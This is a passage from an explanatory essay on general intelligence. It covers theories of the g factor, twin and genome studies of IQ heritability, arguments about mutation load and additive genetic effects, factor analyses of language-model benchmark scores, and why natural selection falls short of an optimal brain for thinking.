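The traditional explanation is a common cause. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, one of its main defenders in the late twentieth century, thought of it as the speed or efficiency of neural processing. Others have identified it with a network linking the parietal and frontal lobes. If a common cause accounts for half the variance in each of the three tests, and the rest is specific to each test, every pair will correlate at 0.5.

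Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a common cause. Suppose the brain has 15 independent processes of equal importance and each test uses ten of them. Vocabulary uses processes 1 to 10, arithmetic uses 6 to 15, and rotation uses 1 to 5 and 11 to 15. Any two tests share five processes, but no process is used in all three. Each pair of tests therefore correlates at 0.5, which gives the same table of correlations as before.

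Kovacs and Conway (2016) propose in *Process Overlap Theory* that a test draws on some processes specific to its content, such as those for handling words or shapes, and on executive processes that many tests share, such as keeping attention on a goal. A weak executive process could then limit performance on many tests, even when the specific processes work well.

The third explanation is mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. Abilities may start out unrelated and help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary helps a child follow explanations in arithmetic, and better reasoning helps the child work out new words. In a simplified version with two abilities, the levels they finally reach are

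$$x_1=K_1+m\,x_2,\qquad x_2=K_2+m\,x_1$$

where K is the level that each ability would reach alone and m is how much it gains from the other. If K₁ and K₂ vary equally and are unrelated, solving the equations gives a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²) between the final abilities. With m = 1/4, the correlation is 0.47, which is typical of human tests.

All three explanations can fit the same correlations, so factor analysis cannot show which is right. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Only psychometric g is well established. If Jensen was right, engineers might improve everything a brain-like machine does by improving one property of it. If Thomson or van der Maas was right, there may be no such property, and engineers would have to get many components right or build a learner whose abilities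 support each other.

### Twins, siblings and genomes

Heritability is the share of the differences in a population that goes with genetic differences, under the conditions in which that population lives. The traditional way to estimate it is to compare relatives. Hsu reproduces these figures for IQ:

| Pairs | Correlation in IQ | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins, same home | 0.82 | 1,684 |
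| Identical twins, different homes | 0.77 | 87 |
| Full siblings, same home | 0.47 | over 100,000 |
| Full siblings, different homes | 0.38 | 144 |
| Adoptive siblings, not related | 0.05 | 471 |

Similarity in IQ roughly follows the proportion of genes two people share, and growing up in the same home adds little. But the samples of separated relatives are small, and adoption agencies do not place children at random.

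Ordinary twins provide much larger samples. Fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people, and identical twins share all of it. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, doubling the gap between their correlations gives an estimate of heritability. Hsu lists nearly 11,000 pairs from six research sites in four countries. The correlations were between 0.67 and 0.83 for identical twins and between 0.43 and 0.58 for fraternal twins. Doubling the gap at each site gives heritabilities from 42 per cent in Ohio to 70 per cent in Australia. Age probably explains part of the spread. In *The Heritability of General Cognitive Ability Increases Linearly from Childhood to Young Adulthood*, Haworth, Wright and colleagues (2010) found that the estimate rose from 41 per cent at age nine to 66 per cent at seventeen.

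Genome-wide studies compare DNA from very many people, looking across the genome for variants that are slightly more common among those with higher test scores. *Genome-wide Association Meta-analysis in 269,867 Individuals Identifies New Genetic and Functional Links to Intelligence* (Savage, Jansen et al., 2018) found 205 regions of the genome with such variants. Each variant has a tiny effect. A score that combined them accounted for at most 5.2 per cent of the differences in test results among people outside the study, far below the heritability that twin studies suggest.

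The shortfall has at least two causes. The samples are still too small to measure thousands of tiny effects accurately, and Hsu had estimated that this would take about a million people. Standard genome-wide studies also miss most rare variants. Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic Analysis of Family Data Reveals Additional Genetic Effects on Intelligence and Personality*, studied about 20,000 members of Scottish families, who share rare variants with their relatives, and attributed more than half of the genetic variance in intelligence to variants that the usual methods capture poorly.

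Some of the associations that genome-wide studies find are not direct effects of a person's genes. Parents who pass on variants that go with higher scores may also provide more books or a better school. Comparing siblings helps to separate direct genetic effects from those of the family, because each child inherits a random selection of each parent's variants. Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship Genome-wide Association Analyses Decrease Bias in Estimates of Direct Genetic Effects*, compared 178,086 siblings and found smaller effects on cognitive ability and education than ordinary studies had. Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, found that genetic scores predicted cognitive differences between families about 60 per cent more strongly than differences between siblings. Families' social and economic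 position explained most of the gap. Some genetic effects remained within families, so genes do cause some of the differences in test scores.

### Brain size, schooling and the rise in scores

People with larger brains score slightly better on IQ tests on average. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of Differing Methods, Disputed Estimates and Discordant Interpretations*, pooled studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. This means the two measures share about 6 per cent of their variance (0.24 squared). Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The Causal Influence of Brain Size on Human Intelligence*, found a correlation of 0.18 when they compared siblings. Comparing siblings reduces the influence of differences in family background, such as nutrition, that might affect both brain size and test scores. Brain size therefore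 probably has some effect on IQ, though people with equally large brains can differ in IQ almost as much as people in general.

Schooling also raises IQ scores. More intelligent children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing graduates with early leavers would exaggerate its effect. To avoid this, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, selected studies that corrected for earlier test scores, used changes in the school-leaving age, or compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for enrolment. In data on more than 600,000 people, an extra year of education added between one and five IQ points.

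The largest known environmental effect on test scores is the Flynn effect, a rise in raw scores over the past century of as much as 30 IQ points in some cases. Genetic change is too slow to explain it. Hsu points out that American adults in 1900 had about seven years of schooling on average, and that average height in Europe also rose by nearly two standard deviations as diet and hygiene improved. The gains in test scores were uneven. James Flynn, after whom the effect is named, thought that the correlations behind g hold only among people living in the same social conditions, and that different skills can change independently over time.

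Intelligence can be highly heritable and still change this much in a few generations because heritability, like g, doesn't reflect influences that affect everybody equally. If better schools gave every child 20 points, the differences between children would stay the same, and so would the genetic share of those differences. Twin studies also cover a limited range of environments, since nearly all of the children attended school for years. Hsu notes that estimates of heritability can be much smaller where poverty or malnutrition is common.

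*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that language, mathematics, writing and science mostly appeared after the human brain had stopped evolving substantially, so people's growing abilities over the last 50,000 years came from accumulated tools and institutions. It is uncertain whether language appeared that late, but algebra certainly did. Much of what an educated adult can do therefore depends on what earlier people left behind, and a machine can learn from that too.

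### Defects in a shared design

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, argues that the most intelligent people need not have better-designed brains and may instead have better copies of the same design. Grace therefore considers it a mistake to infer from the genetic findings that, because the brains of the least and the most intelligent people are almost identical, an AI that reached the bottom of the human range would need only a small further improvement to reach the top.

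Grace compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the engineering of a fast one, so repairing it might take an afternoon. Getting from the first car that moved to a rocket car took engineers far longer. Someone building a car from scratch could therefore match the slowest car in the yard and still be far from matching the fastest.

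Harmful mutations may cause some of the differences in human intelligence. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them slowly. Those still present make up the population's mutation load. Suppose a harmful version of a gene arises by mutation once in every 100,000 copies per generation, and that people who carry one copy have 1 per cent fewer children. The harmful version becomes more common until selection removes copies as fast as mutation adds them, which happens at a frequency of about 0.00001/0.01, or one copy in a thousand. With thousands of such genes, everyone carries some harmful versions, and some people carry more than others.

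That calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain. If mutation load causes most of the variation in intelligence, people would differ in this way whether the next improvement to the design was easy or almost impossible, so AI engineers could learn very little from these differences about how hard their task is.

Grace said the argument would be weaker if the harm a mutation does were closely related to the difficulty of designing an equivalent improvement. She also said it depends on what causes the variation, which she did not claim to know in 2015. Hill and colleagues described their findings as consistent with a balance between mutation and selection, and their results give her some support because selection tends to keep harmful variants rare. But common variants, schooling and health also contribute, so mutation load is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

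A reader of the post asked whether computers might also improve quickly by becoming better copies of a single design. Grace replied that this is easy only when someone already has a good design and a broken copy of it. The best existing AI is by definition the best anyone has designed, and it would be strange if a heavily funded field had a much better design but only faulty versions of it. This seems right for a design as a whole, although a programming bug or a badly run training process can temporarily hold a good design back.

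Grace also wrote that she thought AI far beyond human abilities was likely. Her argument is about what engineers can infer from differences between people, and it leaves conclusion B open.

### Adding up the good variants

Hsu, starting from a similar picture, estimated that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence and that the less common version of each usually lowers it. His data set was small and, by his own account, noisy. He also argues that the variants' effects roughly add up. Nobody has the better version of all 10,000, so he concludes that a person who did would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

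Everyone has two copies of each gene, so 10,000 variants give 20,000 places where a person has either the better or the worse version. If the two versions are equally common and every variant has the same size of effect, an average person has 10,000 better copies. The number varies between people like the number of heads in 20,000 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √(20,000 × ½ × ½), or about 71. The best genotype has 10,000 more better copies than average, which puts it 10,000/71, or about 141, standard deviations above the mean. Hsu's figure is about 100 because he uses a rougher formula, the square root of the number of variants.

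The result depends heavily on how common the worse versions are. If there are N variants and the worse version of each has frequency p, the best genotype is √(2Np/(1 − p)) standard deviations above the mean.

| Frequency of the worse version | Worse copies in an average person | Standard deviation | Best genotype, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10,000 | 71 | 141 |
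| 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 42 | 47 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The bottom row is close to a pure mutation-load account, and in it a person with no harmful variants would be remarkable but not beyond the best people who have lived. Hsu puts the mathematician John von Neumann at about six standard deviations above the mean and believes that genotypes exist that would exceed von Neumann by as much as he exceeded an ordinary person. That would take twelve standard deviations, which is possible in the middle row but not in the bottom one. Hsu's estimate of the frequency was between 0.1 and 0.2.

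He has several reasons for thinking that the effects add up. Relatives resemble each other in IQ roughly in proportion to the genes they share, as simple addition predicts. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in every generation, so selection works mostly on variants that help whatever other genes they are combined with. Breeders who assume additive effects also get good results. Maize breeders have selected for high or low oil content for more than a hundred generations, and their two strains now differ by 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm hens lay nearly one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens.

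Another of Hsu's reasons counts against the extrapolation. He explains that genetic variants can interact strongly inside the body while their effects still seem to add up across a population. When the variants are rare, hardly anyone carries any particular two together, so their interactions barely affect the differences between people. Hsu calls this "linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets". But the best genotype is a combination that has never occurred, and we cannot learn from data on ordinary people how all of its parts would work together.

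Even a slight curve would ruin the estimate. Suppose a person whose variants add up to x standard deviations above the mean falls short of that by x²/200. At three standard deviations the shortfall is 0.045, which is less than one IQ point and too small for any study to detect. At 141 standard deviations the shortfall is about 100, and the best genotype would produce lower intelligence than many with fewer good variants.

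Height can be used to check Hsu's method, which gave about the same number of variants for height as for intelligence. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about seven centimetres, so the same calculation predicts a man more than eleven metres tall. His bones and heart would fail long before he reached that height. Brains have physical limits too, and some variants that raise test scores may be harmful in other ways, which is one reason selection might not have spread them.

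The breeding experiments still show that selection can move a trait well beyond its original range. But breeders grew every generation and kept only the plants that thrived, so they never relied on a prediction from a hundred standard deviations away. Hsu is probably right that some possible human genomes would produce greater intelligence than any person has had, but 100 and 141 are not credible estimates of how much greater.

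This is compatible with Grace's argument. A person free of harmful variants could be more intelligent than anyone alive and would still have a brain of ordinary human design. Biologists could move toward such a genome by changing genes one at a time, without understanding how the brain works, whereas an AI engineer has no working human design to repair.

### The same statistics applied to AI models

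Ilić and Gignac recently analysed AI models' test scores as if the models were people. They started with 3,862 language models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates until 591 were left, and compared the remaining models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. Both numbers are higher than is usual for people.

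The tests are part of the reason. Many had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces random error, and language models do not get tired. The tests were also all in text, and none measured spatial ability. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure.

Later analyses found the same pattern with different models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. It concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The number of factors varies between analyses, however. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of only 29 models that found three related factors, for comprehension, language modelling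 and reasoning.

Scores on different tests correlate among AI models for at least one reason that does not apply to people. Developers design each new model to beat earlier ones at nearly everything, so scores rise together in any sample that spans several years. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tried to correct for this. Among 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. It still accounted for 77 per cent after the paper subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, so progress over time does not fully explain the general factor.

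The same analysis suggests that g among models has been weakening. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among those released in the following six months. Each group contained only seven models, too few to establish a trend.

It also reports that most of the remaining correlations were negative after the general factor was removed, and concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the average was −0.24, and removing the general factor would produce an average of about −0.25 even if there were no real trade-off. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that factor, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. The remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on another.

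The causes of the general factor should be easier to study in models than in people, because developers can train two models that differ only in size or data and compare them. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. This is much stronger than the link between human brain volume and IQ, though the models also varied far more in size than brains do. Shared training text, architecture and tuning towards popular benchmarks could all contribute to the correlations between tests.

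In *Defining Intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) proposed that AGI should mean the shared variance in AI systems' performance, by analogy with g in people. Ilić and Gignac discuss this proposal but call their own factor "artificial general ability", partly because their tests were narrow and partly because the models might be showing learned expertise rather than intelligence.

Shared variance is a poor definition of AGI for the same reason as in the pocket calculator example, since a collection of weak models can have a very strong general factor. If every model improved until it answered every question correctly, the scores would stop varying and there would be no general factor. By this definition, AGI would disappear just as the models mastered the tests. This is already a practical problem because developers' best models reach the top of a benchmark within a few years, after which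 their scores no longer distinguish them.

A common factor across models shows that, within the group studied, a model's score on one benchmark helps predict its scores on others. But it gives no information about an ability that all the models lack. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test drops out of the analysis, however important the missing ability is.

### Scoring AI on human abilities

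*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, avoids this problem by measuring how much a system can do against the standard of a well-educated adult. It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed through a century of factor analysis. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow skills below those. The paper scores ten broad abilities at up to 10 per cent each, so a system that matches the adult on all of them scores 100 per cent.

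| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are old now, but GPT-5's profile shows why human test results are a poor guide to machines. A person who is excellent at mathematics and reading almost certainly also has a working long-term memory, so an examiner need not check. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories. A factor analysis of these two models would have left out memory storage, because both scored zero on it.

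Strength in one area can also hide a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that users often paste whole collections of documents into a model's working memory to make up for its inability to learn from experience. They consider this inefficient and doubt it would be enough for work that builds up over days or weeks.

The total score is less informative than the profile of scores for each ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that psychologists developed the underlying theory independently of AI, but that the choice of tests and weights for machines came later and was a matter of judgement. If knowledge, reading and mathematics counted for 20 per cent each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would have scored 74 instead of 57. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing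 the profile along with the total.

The theory came from factor analysis of human test scores, which identifies abilities on which people differ. It can therefore miss abilities that every healthy person has to the same degree, some of which might be essential to general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by adding tasks that most people find trivial, such as noticing that something in a video is physically impossible. A machine that scored 100 would have matched an educated adult on everything in the framework, but it could still lack an ability that no one thought to test because all healthy people have it.

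## Why natural selection does not produce the best possible brain

Conclusion B leans most heavily on step 4 of the argument, that natural selection made the human brain good enough and not optimal.

Natural selection happens when individuals differ, pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and leave more or fewer surviving offspring because of them. Variants that increase the number of surviving offspring become more common. Over many generations this can produce organs as intricate as the eye. But the process raises reproductive success in the environments where earlier generations lived, and it raises intelligence only when intelligence contributes to that success. Suppose a gene variant improved people's reasoning, so that they found more food and raised 2 per cent more children. If it also increased their need for food, and they lost 3 per cent of their children in famines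 as a result, the variant would disappear.

### What a better brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) use these figures in *The Wisdom of Nature* to explain why a brain that would serve people well today might have been a burden to their ancestors, who were often short of food. Walking upright also limited the size of the birth canal, and a baby's head had to fit through it. Babies could have been born with smaller heads and grown more after birth, but a longer childhood was far more dangerous for hunter-gatherers than it is now. Animals tend to have smaller brains where a large one brings less benefit. For example, bats that hunt in open air, with few obstacles to avoid, have small brains for their size.

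A simple model shows where selection stops. Let x be brain size, and suppose that its benefit to reproduction grows with the logarithm of x, while its cost grows in proportion to x:

$$W(x)=a\ln x-c\,x$$

Reproductive success W is highest where a/x = c, so natural selection favours a brain size of a/c. A brain larger than this would still bring extra benefits, but the extra drawbacks would outweigh them. If food became so plentiful that c halved, the favoured size would double. Nobody knows the real curves, but any benefit that levels off, combined with drawbacks that keep growing, gives a similar result.

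Single genes can involve trade-offs too. Bostrom and Sandberg mention a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the rate of childhood diarrhoea and may protect the developing brain. Selection acts weakly on harm that comes late in life, after most people have had children.

### Inherited structures and local optima

Every brain is a slightly altered version of its parents' brains, and each version had to keep an animal alive, so odd arrangements can persist. One nerve to the voice box runs from the brain down into the chest, loops around an artery near the heart and runs back up the neck. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a short route to the gills. The detour grew as necks got longer, and in a giraffe it is several metres long.

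In his 1977 article *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer who uses whatever is lying around, unlike an engineer, who works from a plan and chooses materials to suit it. Legs became wings, and part of the jaw became part of the ear. He thought the human brain developed in a similar way, and compared the growth of new cortex over older structures to putting a jet engine on an old horse cart. Neuroscientists have since rejected the idea that newer brain parts just sit on top of older ones, but the human brain is still a modified primate brain. Engineers also inherit old designs, but they can discard them and start again.

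A design is at a local optimum when every small change makes it worse, even if some large change would make it better. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller one is more prone to infection, so natural selection may be unable to eliminate it gradually.

The same thing could happen to a gene that affects memory. Suppose two mutations in it together would greatly improve memory, but either one alone reduces its carriers' offspring by 1 per cent. If each mutation arises in one copy of the gene in 100 million per generation, selection will keep each at a frequency of about one in a million. A population of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies of the gene, so on average only 0.04 of a copy carries one of the mutations. The other mutation would occur in such a copy about once in 2.5 billion generations. An engineer who understood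 the gene could make both changes at once. Real populations escape from local optima more easily when the environment changes or when the intermediate step reduces offspring by much less than 1 per cent.

Some designs are less likely to get stuck, but the economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that systems which evolve easily tend to carry a lot of spare capacity. In a toy problem he cites, blind search could find new functions for a circuit with sixteen logic gates but not for one with four. He suspects that human brains have similar spare capacity, and that an emulated brain doing a single job might manage with 50 to 90 per cent of its modules removed. This is speculative, and removing modules would make the brain more efficient, not more generally intelligent, because on Hanson's account people are general because they have so many modules to combine.

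### Time and chance

A useful variant also needs time to spread. In each generation, an advantage of s multiplies the ratio of copies of the gene with the variant to copies without it by about 1 + s. For the variant to go from 0.01 to 50 per cent of all copies, this ratio has to grow about 10,000-fold, which takes ln(10,000)/s, or 9.2/s, generations. Bostrom and Sandberg give 92 generations, or 2,300 years, for an advantage of 10 per cent, and 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, for an advantage of 0.1 per cent.

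They call the variant recessive, meaning that it helps only people who inherit two copies, but their figures fit a variant that helps people who inherit just one. A recessive variant with an advantage of 0.1 per cent would take about ten million generations, because at first almost nobody would have two copies. Writing is only about 5,500 years old, or 220 generations, and for most of that time few people could read, so selection has had little opportunity to adapt brains to it.

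Some useful variants never spread. Most new mutations disappear within a few generations because their few carriers happen to leave no descendants who inherit them. Drift, the random change in how common a variant is, matters more in small populations. The diversity of human DNA suggests that, over most of prehistory, drift was as strong as it would be in an idealised population of about 10,000 people. This number is the effective population size, N; the actual population was larger.

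Those 10,000 people have 20,000 copies of each gene. A new mutation with no effect on reproduction therefore has a 1 in 20,000 chance of eventually replacing every other version, since each copy is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. For a mutation with an advantage of s per copy, the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived the chance of this happening:

$$P=\frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-4Ns}}$$

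| Advantage per copy | Chance of replacing all other versions | Compared with a mutation that has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20,000 | the same |
| 0.000005 | 1 in 18,100 | 1.1 times |
| 0.00005 | 1 in 8,600 | 2.3 times |
| 0.0005 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 50 | 400 times |

Selection begins to make a real difference when a mutation's advantage reaches about 1/(2N), or 0.00005 when N is 10,000. A mutation with an advantage well below that is hardly more likely to spread than a neutral one. A mutation with a disadvantage of 0.00005 is still nearly a third as likely as a neutral one to spread to the whole population, so some slightly harmful mutations become universal.

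Suppose, for illustration, that an extra 15 IQ points had given prehistoric people 1 per cent more surviving children. A mutation worth 0.05 points would then have had an advantage of about 0.00003, which is below the limit at which selection outweighs drift. A hundred such mutations would be worth five points if their effects added up, but selection would barely have favoured any of them. Selection could still have improved the brain through mutations with larger effects, so drift explains only why small improvements are missing.

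### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg take seriously the suspicion that attempts to enhance human beings will do worse than nature. In what they call the evolutionary optimality challenge, they ask why, if a proposed change would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. Without an answer, we should expect the change to have a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer, and each can apply to intelligence.

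One reason is that the trade-offs have changed since the human brain evolved. Faster brain growth in the womb would once have killed mothers and babies and used up scarce food. Caesarean sections and plentiful food have made both problems much smaller, so a change to the brain that was once harmful overall might now be worth having. A machine is not born and does not have to find its own food, so its designers face different constraints.

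Another answer is value discordance, a mismatch between what people want and what increases reproduction. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. Suppose a drug made people much better at mathematics but also so absorbed in it that they had fewer children. That would explain why people had not evolved the same ability, though many mathematicians might still take the drug. Bostrom and Sandberg insist on identifying such an effect, because if nobody can think of a way that greater mathematical ability would have reduced reproduction, the drug may have an unknown and possibly dangerous side effect.

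The last kind of answer is an evolutionary restriction, such as a local optimum, a time lag or a material that living things cannot make. Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that animals could have evolved high-performance silicon chips to assist their neurons, however useful the chips might have been. Cells build with proteins in water, using weak chemical forces. But showing that evolution could not have used silicon does not meet the challenge if cells could have achieved the same effect in some other way. The strength of this answer therefore depends largely on how neurons compare with chips in speed and other respects.

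Bostrom and Sandberg compare changed trade-offs to fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads, and value discordance to turning a BMW into a container for collecting rain. A mediocre mechanic could do either, but the mechanic starts with a finished car, just as someone who wants to improve a human brain starts with a working one. An AI engineer doesn't start with a working brain, so these two answers help show that something could think better than a person, but they don't show that anyone has the skill to build it.

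They also don't imply that the brain is badly designed. A touring bicycle is slower than a racing bicycle because it has to carry luggage, which isn't a design flaw. Similarly, the brain might be the best possible organ for a hunter-gatherer who had to be born, grow up and find enough to eat, yet be far from the best possible organ for thinking. It would be badly designed only if another brain could have done the same job better within the same limits. Local optima, lags and drift are reasons to expect some flaws of this kind. Conclusion B could hold without them, because those limits and the brain's purpose are enough to make it fall short of the best thinking device.

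### Where evolved organs come close to the limit

Some biological systems perform so well that engineers have little room to improve on them. Vision in dim light is the best-known example. Experiments in the 1940s showed that people who had adapted to darkness could report flashes of about five to seven photons, the smallest units of light.

Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues went further and claimed that people can perceive one photon, in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016). Three young men sat in the dark and, on each trial, said which of two moments had contained a flash. They were right in 51.6 per cent of the 2,420 trials when the apparatus had sent exactly one photon, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the trials where they felt most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time.

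The overall score of 51.6 per cent is hard to interpret. Tinsley and colleagues estimated that the photon produced a signal in the retina in only about 6 per cent of those trials, because most photons are lost inside the eye. Someone who noticed every such signal and guessed on the other trials would score 6 + 94/2, or 53 per cent. The margin of error is about one percentage point either way, so the score is compatible with perfect use of the retina's signals and nearly compatible with pure guessing.

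Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, doubt the claim. They mention their own experiments, then unpublished, in which people did no better than chance with single photons. Their main result is for a different task, judging which of two dim flashes is brighter. Physics limits how well any detector can do this, because photons arrive at random. A source that averages 100 photons per flash will typically deliver about 10 more or fewer, so nobody can reliably tell it from a source that averages 105. Five observers came close to this limit on average, but they were far from it when they only had to detect whether there had been a flash.

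Recordings from primate retinas suggest that the eye is near the physical limit at comparing dim lights partly because it is well below the limit at detecting them. One pathway in the retina passes on a signal only if at least two photons arrive close together within a pool of about 2,000 light-sensitive cells. This filters out most of the cells' random activity, but it also discards single photons.

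Nerve cells can also come close to carrying as much information as their responses allow. Suppose a cell has four distinguishable levels of response. If it uses them for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the scenes an animal sees, each response carries 1.75 bits of information on average. If it adjusts its sensitivity so that all four levels are equally common, each response carries 2 bits, the most that four levels allow. In 1981 Simon Laughlin found that cells in the blowfly's eye use their response levels nearly equally often for the contrasts in natural scenes. In 1995 Fred Rieke, Deana Bodnar and William Bialek played bullfrogs sounds resembling natural ones and reported that nerve fibres from the ear carried information at up to 90 per cent of the highest rate that the fibres' firing allowed.

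The evidence for economical wiring is weaker. Connections between brain areas take up space and use energy, and several early studies reported that brains are laid out so well that any rearrangement would lengthen the wiring. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, tested this with more detailed maps of 95 areas in the macaque's cortex and 277 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. They kept every connection but used a computer program to swap the positions of areas or neurons, which shortened the total wiring by 32 per cent in the macaque and 48 per cent in the worm. When the program could swap only areas of nearly equal size, which is more realistic, the reduction in the macaque fell to 12.5 per cent.

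A later study of 280 people, *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, found that every brain had a layout with avoidable wiring. But the layouts are not random. In the macaque, 29 per cent of all possible swaps of two areas would shorten the wiring, compared with about half in a random layout.

Kaiser and Hilgetag suggest that long connections are worth the extra wiring because they reduce the number of steps a signal takes between areas. They found that this number was close to the minimum for a network of that size. That is not very impressive, because in their comparison randomly connected networks were also within about 2 per cent of the minimum, on a scale from the fewest possible steps to the most.

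The best results all come from the senses, which limits what we can infer from them about thinking. Animals have needed to see in dim light for hundreds of millions of years, and the physics of light has not changed in that time, so selection had a long time to perfect the eye for a fixed task. It has had much less time to improve abstract reasoning such as algebra, which our ancestors did not need until very recently.

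### The dispute over adaptation

Biologists have argued for decades over how readily to assume that a trait is the best solution to some problem. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked what they called the adaptationist programme in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. The spandrels are the roughly triangular spaces between the arches that hold up the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome resting on rounded arches creates such spaces, but mosaics fill these so neatly that a visitor might think the architect had planned the arches around the pictures. Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits are likewise by-products, or results of drift or of an inherited body plan. They also complained that when one story about a trait's usefulness failed, biologists made up another.

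The research on wiring could be an example, because when the wiring turned out not to be as short as possible, Kaiser and Hilgetag proposed that brains minimise something else. Adaptationists can reasonably reply, as John Maynard Smith did in 1978, that an optimality model need not assume that organisms are perfect. It states a goal and constraints precisely enough for measurements to show that they are wrong, as measurements did for the idea that wiring is as short as possible. The method is a problem only when researchers will accept any goal that fits the data.

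Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection builds complex organs, and adaptationists accept that drift and by-products exist, so the two sides disagree mostly about how common each is. Conclusion B doesn't depend on which side is right. If Gould and Lewontin are right, parts of the brain have features that selection never favoured for their own sake. Even if adaptationists are right and the brain is close to the best for reproduction, that is not the same as being the best for thinking.

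González-Forero (2024) applies the idea of spandrels to brain size, which tripled in the human lineage over about four million years. The model in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* simulates females who divide their energy between growing a brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. A larger brain lets them learn more skills, which bring in more energy. The model reproduced the brain and body sizes of several human ancestors and relatives. Selection in the model favoured a larger supply of egg-producing follicles, and brain size increased, without direct selection for it, because the two were genetically linked through the way the body develops. The link appeared only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what looks like culture that accumulates over generations.

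The result depends a good deal on how the model defines its terms. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) explain in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that the model gives every female the same chance of survival at every age and makes fertility depend only on her follicles. Brain size therefore cannot be under direct selection. Brains are still useful in the model, because skills bring in the energy that grows follicles, but the equations count this as part of development. The model therefore gives a reason to doubt that selection acted on brain size for its own sake, but not to think that intelligence was useless.

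### How strongly selection favoured intelligence

If high intelligence had brought enormous advantages throughout human evolution, brains should have grown quickly. They tripled in size over four million years, or about 160,000 generations, which is an average growth of less than a thousandth of one per cent per generation. By contrast, maize breeders have moved their plants' oil content far beyond its original range in little more than a hundred generations. The brain's slow growth suggests that the advantages of a larger brain only slightly outweighed the disadvantages on average, although growth may have been faster in some periods and absent in others.

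Ancient DNA suggests that selection has continued over the past 10,000 years. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed the genomes of nearly 16,000 people and found strong selection on hundreds of gene variants during that period. Variants associated with better cognitive performance today became more common. This is some evidence that human brains had not reached an optimum before farming began.

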